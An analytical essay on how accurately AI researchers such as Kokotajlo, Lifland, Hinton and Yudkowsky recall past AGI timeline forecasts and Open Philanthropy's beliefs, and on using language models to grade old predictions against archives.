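A person's public writing may differ from what they believed. If the recollection of the confidential 2018 talk is right, the people there were more guarded in public than in private. Suppose one of them now says, "I took short timelines seriously in 2018." Her cautious posts from that year don't show that her memory is wrong, but they would contradict the claim "I was warning people about short timelines in 2018", because that claim describes public behaviour.

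A speaker whose old posts contradict her account can always say that she privately thought otherwise. The checker can then ask for unpublished writing from the time, such as an email or a diary entry, or look at decisions that required a sacrifice. A researcher who left a secure job in 2018 to work on AI risk was probably worried about it, although he may have had other reasons to leave. If the checker finds no such evidence, the fair conclusion is that the account contradicts the public record and that the private belief is unknown.

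Silence is even weaker evidence, because people don't write down most of their opinions. Someone who published nothing about AGI in 2015 may have thought it was far away, or too speculative to mention under her own name. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's median as unknown for 2013 to 2017, when he thought AGI might arrive in his lifetime but left no numbers that the group could find.

An omission is stronger evidence when the person had an obvious reason to mention the subject. If a researcher published a list of the ten greatest risks of AI in 2016 and left out the one he now says worried him most at the time, that counts against his account. Before she finds such a list, the checker should decide that it would count as evidence.

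### From single cases to an error rate

The accounts that people check are rarely typical, because critics search their opponents' archives for mistakes but not their friends'. Someone who has written 5,000 comments and was careless in 1% of them has left 50 careless comments for critics to find. Sagimbayeva and colleagues warn that political parties could use tools that automatically detect inconsistency to harass their opponents, and AI researchers could do the same to one another.

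A collection of selected examples can show that errors happen but not how often, because nobody has counted the accurate statements that seemed too dull to include. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of Yudkowsky's record, describes its own examples as "cherry-picked", because a fuller search might have found more cases in his favour. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, calls its collection a convenience sample. It found that most of the predictions overestimated progress, but says that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect impressive AI.

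To get a rate, the checker has to choose the accounts before she knows which are wrong. She could take every episode of three AI podcasts from 2025, list each statement in which a guest describes a past view, and draw 100 at random. Only then does she open the archive. She reports all 100 verdicts, including the uninformative ones. With invented results, that might give:

| Verdict | Accounts |
|---|---|
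| Matches | 30 |
| Partly matches | 12 |
| Contradicts | 8 |
| Not comparable | 15 |
| No record | 35 |

The record contradicted 8 of the 50 accounts she could check, or 16%. With so few accounts, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 29%. Counting partial matches as errors would raise the rate to 40%, so she has to say whether she counted them. The 50 accounts she couldn't check add even more uncertainty, because the rate in the whole sample could be anywhere from 8%, if they were all accurate, to 58%, if they were all wrong. If several accounts came from the same guest, the result would also be less certain than the interval suggests, because one person with a poor memory could have made most of the errors.

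Researchers have run similar checks on academic citations, which also describe what somebody said earlier. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such studies. One examined 3,347 citations in eight leading psychology journals and classed 81% as accurate. The other examined 250 citations in journals such as *Nature* and *Science* and found that 25% misrepresented their sources. It used four verdicts much like the ones above, from "fully substantiated" to "impossible to substantiate". The scientists who wrote those citations could have reread the papers, but podcast guests usually speak from memory, so an error rate below 20% among the guests would be surprisingly good.

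### Searching and grading with language models

A language model can cheaply read ten years of posts by a hundred researchers, which is more than one person could read. In a 2025 online discussion of old takeoff forecasts, one participant hoped that people would use language models to grade both sides' past predictions. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes a similar project in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*. He gave a model the front-page discussions from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, for every day of December 2015. The model picked out the most prescient and most mistaken comments and graded individual users. The 930 queries cost about $58 and took around an hour.

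Karpathy enjoyed the results but did not report comparing them with human grades. His instructions also told the model to use hindsight, which suits judging who turned out to be right. Hindsight would be a poor way to find out what somebody meant in 2015, because a model with information about the outcome may interpret a vague remark as a clear prediction of it. To check a recollection, a researcher should give the model the old text without the later account and have it describe the view the text expresses before comparing the two.

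*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) compares a person with a model at finding predictions in a text. Its author listed 33 predictions from Kokotajlo's 2021 post, then gave the same text to o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. o3-mini listed 29, and the author accepted 23 of them as valid, including two he had missed. The model merged some predictions and left out others. It also invented dates, such as when it turned a passage about 2024 into a prediction about China and Taiwan for 2030. It later graded that prediction as though 2030 had already happened.

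The model's scores for the accuracy of the predictions differed from the author's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web, and current models are far stronger, so this gap is weak evidence of how well they would grade. The author's grades were also a rough standard, since he spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. His summary table contains two wrong totals, and a reader who spotted them then made an arithmetic mistake too.

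Models may also answer questions that have no answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that writes forecasting questions and later decides how they turned out. An expert checked a random 100 and found three that the system should have cancelled as unanswerable. It had cancelled only one. Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but this kind of error matters for recollections because "not comparable" and "no record" may be the right verdicts for a large share of accounts. A model that fails to give them will report matches and contradictions that don't exist.

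Asking a model what somebody used to believe without giving it the documents is a mistake. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to identify who wrote various quotations, and leading ones such as GPT-5.1 named the right author only about a quarter of the time. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores. Models also make up sources. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that about 55% of responses cited at least one paper that no index lists.

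An ordinary computer program can catch invented quotations by searching for the exact words in a saved copy of the source. *GRACE* (2026), which describes a set of questions about Canadian law, separates quotations that are identical to the source from those that differ only in spacing or punctuation and those that a model made by joining separate fragments. It accepts joined fragments if each one is in the law, because a manual check found that the model typically joined the opening of a provision to a paragraph that applied, which is legally valid. But in a quotation from a researcher's old post, the missing words could be "I doubt that", so the program should send every joined quotation to a person for review.

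A program that checks whether a quotation's words appear in the archive will miss quotations cut in a way that changes their meaning. Suppose a post reads, "AGI by 2030 is likely if progress speeds up tenfold, which I don't expect." If a model quotes only "AGI by 2030 is likely", the program will accept the quotation because the words match, even though the cut reverses the author's meaning. The coders therefore need to see the whole paragraph around each quotation and any comment the post was answering.

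A genuine quotation may not fully support the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models 222 medical questions and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation from official guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. Most of the others had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guidelines for better quotations, the share with full support rose to 85%, so the guidelines usually contained the evidence and the model had quoted too little of it. A second language model judged the support, after the researchers had tested its judgements against people's.

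Search tools can't find what was never put online. Yudkowsky had already asked language models to search before he published his request, and he told readers not to repeat that work. He wanted to hear from people who had been inside the organisation and might know something that isn't in the public archive.

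## Timelines: researchers describing their own earlier forecasts

Few researchers have left enough dated forecasts for anyone to follow their timelines over several years. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have, and they compiled their own forecasts in January 2026. The AI Futures Project post in which they responded to the newspapers also lists the median years both men have forecast for AGI since 2018, often with a quotation and a link. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

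### Kokotajlo's medians since 2018

Lifland's post gives Kokotajlo's medians as a single series. The third column of this table shows the kind of evidence for each one.

| Date | Median | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Stated at the time, but about a "point of no return" |
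| August 2021 | 2029 | Recalled in late 2022 |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | Recalled later, while he worked at OpenAI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | No year in the quotation; recalled in February 2025 |
| November 2023 | 2027 | Stated at the time, but about automating remote jobs |
| January 2024 | 2027 | No quotation |
| February 2024 | 2027 | Stated at the time |
| January 2025 | 2027 | Stated at the time |
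| February 2025 | 2028 | Stated at the time |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Stated at the time by a colleague, about an "intelligence explosion" |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Stated at the time |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Stated at the time |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Stated at the time |

Only six of the fifteen entries are AGI medians that Kokotajlo stated at the time, the earliest in February 2024. By then his median had fallen from about 2070 to 2027. Everything known about that fall comes from inferences, recollections and forecasts of other events.

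His median date for AGI almost certainly moved earlier. In 2018 he gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, and less than three years later he gave a related event a 50% chance by 2030. How fast his median moved, and in which months, is much less certain than a graph with a point for each date makes it look.

### Recalling a median of 2029

The figure for August 2021 comes from a review that Kokotajlo wrote under his story *What 2026 looks like*, shortly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He recalled that his median when he wrote the story had been "something like 2029". The story ends in 2026, but he explained that he had an unfinished draft for 2027 in which AI takes over, and that he had expected the "singularity", a period of explosive technological change, around 2027 to 2029.

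He wanted this on the record because he thought many readers who expected AGI in twenty years or more had found the story plausible without noticing what it implied. He challenged them to name an ability that AI would need to speed up AI research or take over, and that the AIs in the story didn't have even in a weak form. This is a reasonable way to support a recollection, since anyone can reread the 2021 text and judge. But the text can show only that he expected dramatic events soon after 2026, not whether his median was 2029 or 2032. The unfinished draft would be better evidence, if a dated copy exists.

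By the time of the review, his median had apparently fallen to 2027, so a pull towards that view would have made him remember an earlier year than the real one. For example, if his median in August 2021 was really 2031 and he recalled 2029, the shift ratio would be (2029 − 2031) ÷ (2027 − 2031), or 0.5, similar to the values found in the psychological experiments. That error would be only two years, and a much larger one is unlikely. In November 2020 he already gave even odds of a point of no return by 2030, so he probably didn't have an AGI median in the 2040s nine months later.

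He gave 2029 again in a later comment about his views when he joined OpenAI. The two recollections agree, but he may have been repeating what he wrote the first time.

For December 2022, Lifland's list gives 2027 and quotes the same review, but Kokotajlo wrote there only that his timelines had "shortened somewhat". The year comes from February 2025, when he wrote that his median was now 2028, "up from the 2027 it's been at since 2022". The 2027 figure for the first year of that period depends on his memory, but from late 2023 on, his account closely matches his dated forecasts. In November 2023 he gave 2027 as his median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. In February 2024 he expected to need his money within three years, because that was about when AGI would become 50% likely. In January 2025 he still gave 2027.

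### The point of no return and a missing forecast

The November 2020 entry isn't a forecast of AGI. A month earlier, Kokotajlo (2020) had argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the important date is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk from AI. He described several ways this could happen. Developers might be about to deploy a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align. Narrow AI systems might spread through the economy faster than safety research could keep up. Persuasion tools might also divide the public so badly that it could no longer take the risk seriously.

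The last two don't require AGI, and Kokotajlo thought the point of no return might come years before anybody deployed superhuman AGI. A 50% chance of reaching that point by 2030 is therefore compatible with an AGI median of 2033 or 2035. Lifland quotes the sentence in full, so a careful reader can see that the date is for the point of no return, but he includes it in the AGI series without distinguishing it from the other dates.

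*Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020) may contain a better record. In this August 2020 thread, users of the forum LessWrong posted their probability distributions for when AGI would arrive. In one answer, apparently Kokotajlo's, the writer reasons that transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) will probably arrive within about five years if it needs no more than a hundred-thousandfold increase in computing power. He knew that his timelines were shorter than most people's and wrote that he would either look foolish or be right, in which case "we're doomed". Another participant proposed using Kokotajlo's answer as the earliest plausible date for AGI.

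Lifland's list doesn't include this thread. It would help explain the steepest drop in the series, from a median of 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. If Kokotajlo was already known in August for unusually short timelines, most of the drop either happened in the first half of the year or comes from reading "40% by 2040" as a median of 2050. The linked distribution would also contain an actual median for AGI or transformative AI, so nobody would have to use one from a forecast about the point of no return. The author edited it slightly on 23 August, so a checker would need to know which version she had.

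### When Kokotajlo joined OpenAI

The list gives two dates for Kokotajlo's arrival at OpenAI. The early 2022 entry quotes his comment that he had a 2029 median "when I joined OpenAI in early 2022". The next entry dates his arrival to late 2022, when his median dropped to 2027. He joined only once, so one of the dates is wrong.

The later date fits the other evidence better. Astral Codex Ten puts his hiring a year after the August 2021 story, which points to the middle or second half of 2022. He must have started by the time of his review that winter, because it mentions non-public things he had seen at the company. None of this gives an exact month. If he did join around August, his comment recalled the event and perhaps the median correctly but placed them about half a year too early. That mistake would be more surprising because he still worked at OpenAI when he made it.

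Correcting the date moves the second 2029 entry from early 2022 to about the middle of the year, but changes no median in the series. The fall to 2027 therefore took a few months instead of most of a year. In the review, he wrote that most of his change of mind came from public information. Because he wrote this within months of the change, it is better evidence of the cause than the timing of the drop. A sharp drop soon after he joined might otherwise suggest that he had learned something inside the company, which an outsider would want to give a lot of weight.

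### Lifland's forgotten reasons

Lifland's own series includes the reasons for most changes, or the lack of them.

| Date | Median | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Starting point |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two AI tests |
| January 2024 | 2038 | "I forget exactly why"; probably fast progress such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | "I forget why"; partly the company of people with shorter timelines |
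| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a forecasting model, and high scores on a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from the finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Adjustments to the new model's output |

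The 2060 figure is also a recollection. Lifland is quoting a remark, beginning with "Before", in which he said his old timelines for transformative AI were similar to those of Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had published probabilities for three different years, so the comparison at least links the recollection to published numbers. The only forecast Lifland found from 2020 was a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone. He isn't sure what he then thought about AGI, "but probably later".

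The January 2024 figure is more reliable, because he gave it in a survey at a workshop. Two years later he could look up the number, but he couldn't remember his reason for it. The two changes he can't properly explain moved his median from 2050 to 2035, accounting for 15 of the 29 years by which it fell between 2021 and April 2025.

Not knowing the reason makes it much harder to learn from his change of mind. If GPT-4 moved him by twelve years, the size of the shift is evidence of how much it surprised an experienced forecaster. If he moved because his colleagues had short timelines, his new median adds little to theirs, and counting it as a separate opinion would count theirs twice. Most people in his position would supply a reason without noticing that they had worked it out afterwards, so "I forget why" is more useful than a confident story. He had no written reason to consult this time,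 whereas in July 2022 he recorded one along with the number.

### What the newspapers compared

Reports that the group had delayed its forecast prompted the post. A typical headline, from the Irish Examiner, was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, on what was apparently a reprint of one of those reports. Lifland objected partly to the articles' tone, since some implied that the group had been confident of AGI in 2027, and partly to their numbers.

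The title of AI 2027 added to the confusion about Kokotajlo's forecast. When the scenario was published in April 2025, 2027 was still his most likely year but no longer his median. Lifland explained on AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. Reporters compared the year in the title with whatever new figure they found.

The Washington Post set it beside Kokotajlo's new median. The Post and three other outlets also used the number on the group's new forecasting website. That number differed from the old one in two further ways. It came from Lifland's assumptions, as the website stated, and it was the model's output when every input was set to its median value, not the median of anyone's forecast.

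Setting every input to its median can give a quite different figure from the median of the model's results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI requires two steps, and that each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. Setting both to their median gives 2 + 2 = 4 years. But the nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is 7. A reporter would need to know which of the two figures a website displays before comparing it with anything.

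The next table shows how much of the delay depends on the choice of figures. All the figures are for AGI, and a year given without a month counts as the middle of that year, as in Lifland's graph.

| Figures compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode, then his median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median both times | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
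| Lifland's median both times | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's mode, then Lifland's median | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

The delay between Kokotajlo's medians is about 70% of the delay in the first row. A reader who mixes up both the statistics and the people gets the delay in the last row, which is three times as long as Kokotajlo's real one.

Even 2.5 years is approximate, because "2028" could mean any time from January to December. In another comment after publication, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028. If that was already his view in April, his median moved by barely two years. In the same comment, he said his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year, which matches the dated change from 2027 to 2028.

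The newspapers correctly reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast back, but they got the size of the change wrong. The group fairly admits that its old medians were not very prominent. The launch post gave Kokotajlo's median, but a reporter who read only the scenario could easily miss it.

Kokotajlo's own brief account was accurate. In November 2025 he wrote that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and had since become a bit longer. The launch post from April supports this. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes his preceding sentence but then paraphrases him as saying that 2027 was "only a central estimate" at publication. Readers would normally take a central estimate to be a median, so the paraphrase reintroduces the error that his sentence corrected. The article also gives a new date of around 2034 for superintelligence, AI far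 beyond the best humans, which looks like a seven-year delay when compared with the 2027 in the scenario's title.

### Forecasts for AGI and for automated coders

The forecasts soon moved the other way. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives the group's views as of April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The group considers this milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

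An automated coder would be a much narrower achievement than AGI, so forecasts for it belong in a separate series. Kokotajlo's automated-coder median moved about a year and a half closer, to mid-2028. Comparing that figure with his January median for AGI would wrongly suggest that he had moved by two and a half years. Comparing it with his April 2025 median for AGI, also 2028, would wrongly suggest that he had returned to his old view. Lifland's older coding forecasts cause a similar problem. His April 2025 median of 2030 was for a "superhuman coder", which the group describes as somewhat more demanding than an automated coder.

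Later in 2026 the group reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again. It also clarified an assumption that affects every earlier entry. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for outside slowdowns, such as government intervention, but the members hadn't thought much about this, and some had assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. The group adopted that assumption for all its forecasts from then on and edited the documents to match.

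A checker who had relied on the old documents would therefore have misunderstood what some of the medians meant, even with the right numbers and dates. The members' later explanation is retrospective, but in this case it is probably more accurate than the record, because they had little to gain from admitting that they had been unclear. Anyone who extends the two series past this point should mark the change, because leaving out government intervention could account for part of a move towards earlier dates.

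### Hinton on how far off he thought AI was

Most researchers leave nothing like these lists, so checks on their recollections depend on a few remarks reported in the press. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told Cade Metz of The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so.

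Eight years earlier, in the New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian described Hinton chatting with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society conference. Hinton said he didn't expect AI to be achieved for decades: "No sooner than 2070." That was at least 55 years away, which agrees with his later remark that he had thought AI was a long way off. He also said it well before he had any reason to present himself as a convert.

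The match is loose, however. Counted from 2015, "30 to 50 years" means 2045 to 2065, and his remark that year rules out that whole range. His later account is consistent with the remark only because it includes the words "or even longer". But he didn't tell Metz which year he was remembering. Counted from 2022, the range is 2052 to 2072, which includes 2070. If he was describing his view just before he changed his mind, the 2015 remark is too early to test the numbers closely.

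In a CBS interview in March 2023, about two months before he spoke to Metz, Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. The lower end of the range he remembered differed by ten years between the two interviews. The milestones differ slightly, and he was speaking off the cuff both times, but it would still be unwise to use either range in a shift ratio. The 2015 remark supports the more general claim that he thought such AI was decades away.

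### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton's best-known forecast is easier to check because there is a video of it. At a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals still have a shortage of radiologists.

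In 2025 Steve Lohr of The New York Times asked Hinton about his 2016 forecast. Hinton replied by email that he had spoken too broadly and had not made clear that he meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The recording supports the first part of his account. He talked about radiologists in general and didn't limit the claim to reading scans, although they also carry out procedures and advise other doctors. The recording neither confirms nor rules out his account that he meant only image analysis. He reasoned that a computer would get far more experience than a person could, which fits the reading of images. His advice to stop training radiologists fits less well, since hospitals would still need people for the rest of the job.

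If anything, he was a little hard on himself in his admission about timing. He had called it completely obvious that the forecast would come true within five years, and that period ended in 2021. But he had also allowed for ten years, and more than a year of those remained when he wrote to Lohr. People who quote the forecast against him often leave out the ten years, as he did in his own summary.

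## What Open Philanthropy believed: memories and documents in one exchange

Unlike Hinton, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who described their own forecasts, Eliezer Yudkowsky described an organisation's past beliefs as an outsider. On 20 December 2025 he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, setting out what he remembered of the views of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He had been giving this account in private, felt guilty that nobody had had a chance to refute it, and asked people who knew more to do so. He wasn't neutral, since his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had sought money from Open Philanthropy.

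By his account, Open Philanthropy expected AGI to be at least 30 years away until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and put the chance of "utter ruin" from AI at 10% or less. He also recalled that the organisation based its funding on these views and promoted them at the expense of better ones. He made the same charge against effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and especially against its members in Oxford.

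Owen Cotton-Barratt replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that there was "a surprising amount of normative judgment in here for a fact check". Yudkowsky had called the beliefs "bad" and said that the people who held them had arrived at them invalidly. Old documents can't show whether those judgments are right, and as another reader pointed out, AGI hasn't arrived yet.

### A median of 30 years

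Yudkowsky's main evidence on timelines was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain, she estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" and when somebody could afford that much. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the organisation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, published his own forecast in 2021.

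| Chance of transformative AI | Cotra's report, 2020 | Karnofsky, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2031 | by 2036 ("at least 10%") |
| 50% | by 2052 | by 2060 |
| Two-thirds | before 2100 | by 2100 |

Cotra's figures here come from *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary of her report published on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The summary gives almost 80% for 2100. A later review on the same blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), puts her median at 2053, and people in the thread used 2050. These dates are 33 and 30 years after 2020, so Yudkowsky remembered the report correctly.

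He also recalled that when the leaders disagreed with Cotra, they generally expected AI later than she did. Karnofsky's forecast supports this recollection, since its median is eight years later than hers. Karnofsky was open to other estimates, though, and wrote in 2021 that he could sympathise with somebody who gave 25% or 75% for 2060, or as much as 40–50% for 2036.

One of the people who replied accepted this part of the account. He was apparently Rohin Shah, since he mentions a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, which published a *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He wrote that if he had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy around 2020, they would be a median of about 30 years and a chance of ruin of about 10%, though this left out a great deal of detail. He said he knew some of this from non-public information. He also thought the organisation's record on timelines looked great in retrospect,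 so he wasn't conceding the point out of sympathy with Yudkowsky's criticism.

The philosopher William MacAskill recalled a different "subjective impression": people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra had forecast in her report, and some close advisers had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017. Cotra, whom Yudkowsky had named as his example, moved her median to 2040 in 2022 and announced the change that August. Her public estimate was therefore already well under 30 years when ChatGPT came out.

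The milestones also differ. Yudkowsky wrote "AGI", while Cotra was forecasting software that could speed up the growth of the world economy tenfold, to 20–30% a year. Matthew Barnett quoted this definition in the thread and said that a median of about 2050 for such an event still seemed reasonable to him. AI might match people at most cognitive work years before the economy grew that fast, in which case Cotra's report implies an AGI median of less than 30 years. Another participant adjusted in the opposite direction and guessed that her 2050 meant about 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy alone. "About 30 years" is a fair rough description under either adjustment, but whether the median was more than 30 years depends on which one is used.

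Karnofsky himself replied. By then he thought transformative AI was more likely than not by about 2031. His median had moved by nearly three decades, so his current view could have led him to remember shorter timelines than he'd had. He avoided this by quoting his 2021 post, which he called the best public description of his state of mind at the time. He added that the post was also broadly right about his views for several years before that. This addition is a recollection, and only one of the post's numbers has an earlier record. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at more than 10%, which agrees with the post's "at least 10%" by 2036, but he gave no median then.

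### A chance of ruin under 10%

Yudkowsky cited a report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, that put the risk of ruin at about 5%. Yudkowsky remembered the number correctly, but Carlsmith raised it to more than 10% in a note added to the report in May 2022.

A participant then cited a post in which Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover "under 10% or over 90%". Yudkowsky had asked for views from before ChatGPT, and the post was dated 15 December 2022, about two weeks too late. But other readers noticed that Karnofsky was quoting a post he had published in August. The participant who had objected to the date accepted this as "decent-ish data".

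Yudkowsky also questioned whether "AI takeover" covered good outcomes as well as bad ones, in which case readers could infer little about ruin from the statement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Karnofsky had meant something catastrophic. Karnofsky later wrote that he agreed with a comment by Habryka, apparently this one, about what Karnofsky's own view had been for most of the period.

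So the person in charge of the AI programme publicly rejected figures below 10% three months before ChatGPT, though we have only recollections of how long he had been doing so. His statement gives the range of opinions he found reasonable, not his own estimate, so he could have thought the risk was exactly 10% or several times that. The exact figure matters because Yudkowsky asked at one point for dissent from "<10%" and at another for views contrary to "10% or lower". Shah ascribed a figure of about 10% to the organisation, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave 10% as his own estimate in his book *The Precipice*. Both figures fit the view that Yudkowsky remembered only if that view includes 10%.

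Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith were representative of the organisation. The documents roughly support this for Cotra but not for Carlsmith, whose original 5% estimate was at most half of the lowest figure that Karnofsky considered reasonable. A commenter who knew the staff, apparently the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, said he had thought Carlsmith's paper "silly at the time". He believed that most people who worked on grants motivated by AI risk had higher estimates. His account is also from memory, and someone at the organisation may well have told Yudkowsky the opposite.

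### Which forecast controlled the grants

Shlegeris doubted that "what Open Phil believed" was a coherent idea, since it had many staff who disagreed with one another and changed over time. Yudkowsky was close to right if the phrase refers to the figures in its best-known reports. As for what the staff thought, Shlegeris remembered many who had median timelines under 30 years and put the risk above 10%. Yudkowsky had chosen a third meaning, the belief that determined how the money was spent.

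Shlegeris answered with a 2016 document in which Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy was making AI risk a priority. Karnofsky wrote that he thought the chance of very advanced AI within 20 years was at least 10%. He said AI would probably have been a focus area even without this belief, but that the belief was important for ranking it as highly as Open Philanthropy planned to.

A funder's median forecast for AI can be far off while most of its money goes to preparing for the chance that AI comes early. In an invented example, a funder gives AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and thinks a grant made today would do 20 times as much good if it does than if it arrives later. The early case then contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of expected good and the later one 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so more than two-thirds of the expected benefit comes from a case the funder considers unlikely. Shlegeris's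 impression was that most of the AI safety money was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures, and that a policy of assuming a 30-year timeline and a risk under 10% would have changed the grants enormously.

Yudkowsky had already refused to accept this kind of evidence. In the post he compared a public "10% by 2036" to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship, telling the passengers that by his analysis there is a 10% chance of it going down as early as next week. When Shlegeris pressed him, Yudkowsky replied that it depended on what would have happened without the man in the suit. He supposed Open Philanthropy thought that without it, even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously. That wasn't clear to him, and he called the influence of the funder's views after ChatGPT "strongly net negative". Shlegeris asked whether his facts were therefore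 beside the point. They largely were, since neither man disputed the 2016 text. They disagreed about whether a belief controls funding when the funder deliberately spends money in case that belief is wrong.

Karnofsky defended the decisions similarly. He recalled spending significant time between 2016 and 2022 on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five, or three years left. Planning notes from those years could confirm this, but he didn't cite any.

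Yudkowsky and Shah also had different memories of what Open Philanthropy told its grantees. Yudkowsky remembered staff advising him to address the Cotra and Carlsmith views if MIRI wanted funding. Shah remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy about a belief while he worked at a research centre it funded. He got no answer, because the person did not want grantees to adapt their opinions to the funder's, and he found this frustrating. Both conversations could have happened, with different employees or in different years. Even if Open Philanthropy had a policy of not sharing its views with grantees, one employee could have ignored it.

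The public list of grants can also mislead. During the argument, a participant said he thought Open Philanthropy had not paid for a set of AI forecasts commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He had searched the grants for Steinhardt's name and university and found no likely match. Steinhardt replied that Open Philanthropy had paid for them. He guessed that the money had gone directly to Hypermind, the forecasting company, so his name wouldn't appear.

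### Tom Davidson's model

Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of promoting the long forecasts at the expense of shorter ones, which led to an argument over a report by Tom Davidson, a researcher there. Davidson extended Cotra's model to allow for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this brought the median forward by ten years, to 2043. That was only 20 years away when the report came out in early 2023, so it was a dissenting view by Yudkowsky's standard, though it appeared two months after ChatGPT.

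Shah expected that the argument had existed well before then, because such reports took more than a year and went through slow expert review. Someone who had been heavily involved in the engineering confirmed this, writing that the basic model and argument had been in a spreadsheet of Davidson's since at least December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results, and a basically final report was ready "well before" ChatGPT.

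A participant's first-hand account is good evidence that the model existed, although nobody in the thread posted a dated copy of the spreadsheet. The later dates are less precise. A year of work starting in December 2021 would have ended in December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, so either the work took less than a year or the report was ready a little later than claimed.

The testimony shows that ChatGPT didn't prompt the research, but not that Open Philanthropy promoted the result before ChatGPT. A suspicious reader could even use the testimony against the funder by asking why the report, if it was finished months earlier, stayed unpublished. Shah anticipated this and argued that for ChatGPT to explain the timing, a big and badly run organisation would have had to notice the change in public mood, revise its strategy, tell its staff, polish a suppressed report and get it past its communications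 team, all in two months. This is a good argument against a sudden reversal, but caution may still have slowed the report down earlier. The participant who remembered a confidential talk in 2018 thought that this kind of secrecy had shaped how the funder's beliefs looked from outside. The speakers at that talk were outsiders who worked closely with Open Philanthropy, and they left no record, or even a hash of one, that anybody can check.

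Shah also denied that the organisation had set out to promote the beliefs in its reports, and remembered the aim as advancing the discussion. Cotton-Barratt had also seen the reports at the time as earnest attempts to publish some reasoning so that others could respond. Yudkowsky accepted that they were earnest but didn't think this made much difference. A funder's report can influence people whatever its purpose, and Shah agreed that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy's views.

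### What people in Oxford expected

The claim about Oxford held up worst, because someone had recorded numerical estimates. MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky had named as an example of the Oxford outlook, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had been wrong about timelines in those years but did not represent his colleagues. He wrote that Toby Ord was a better example, and that Ord's median timeline in 2017 had been 15 years.

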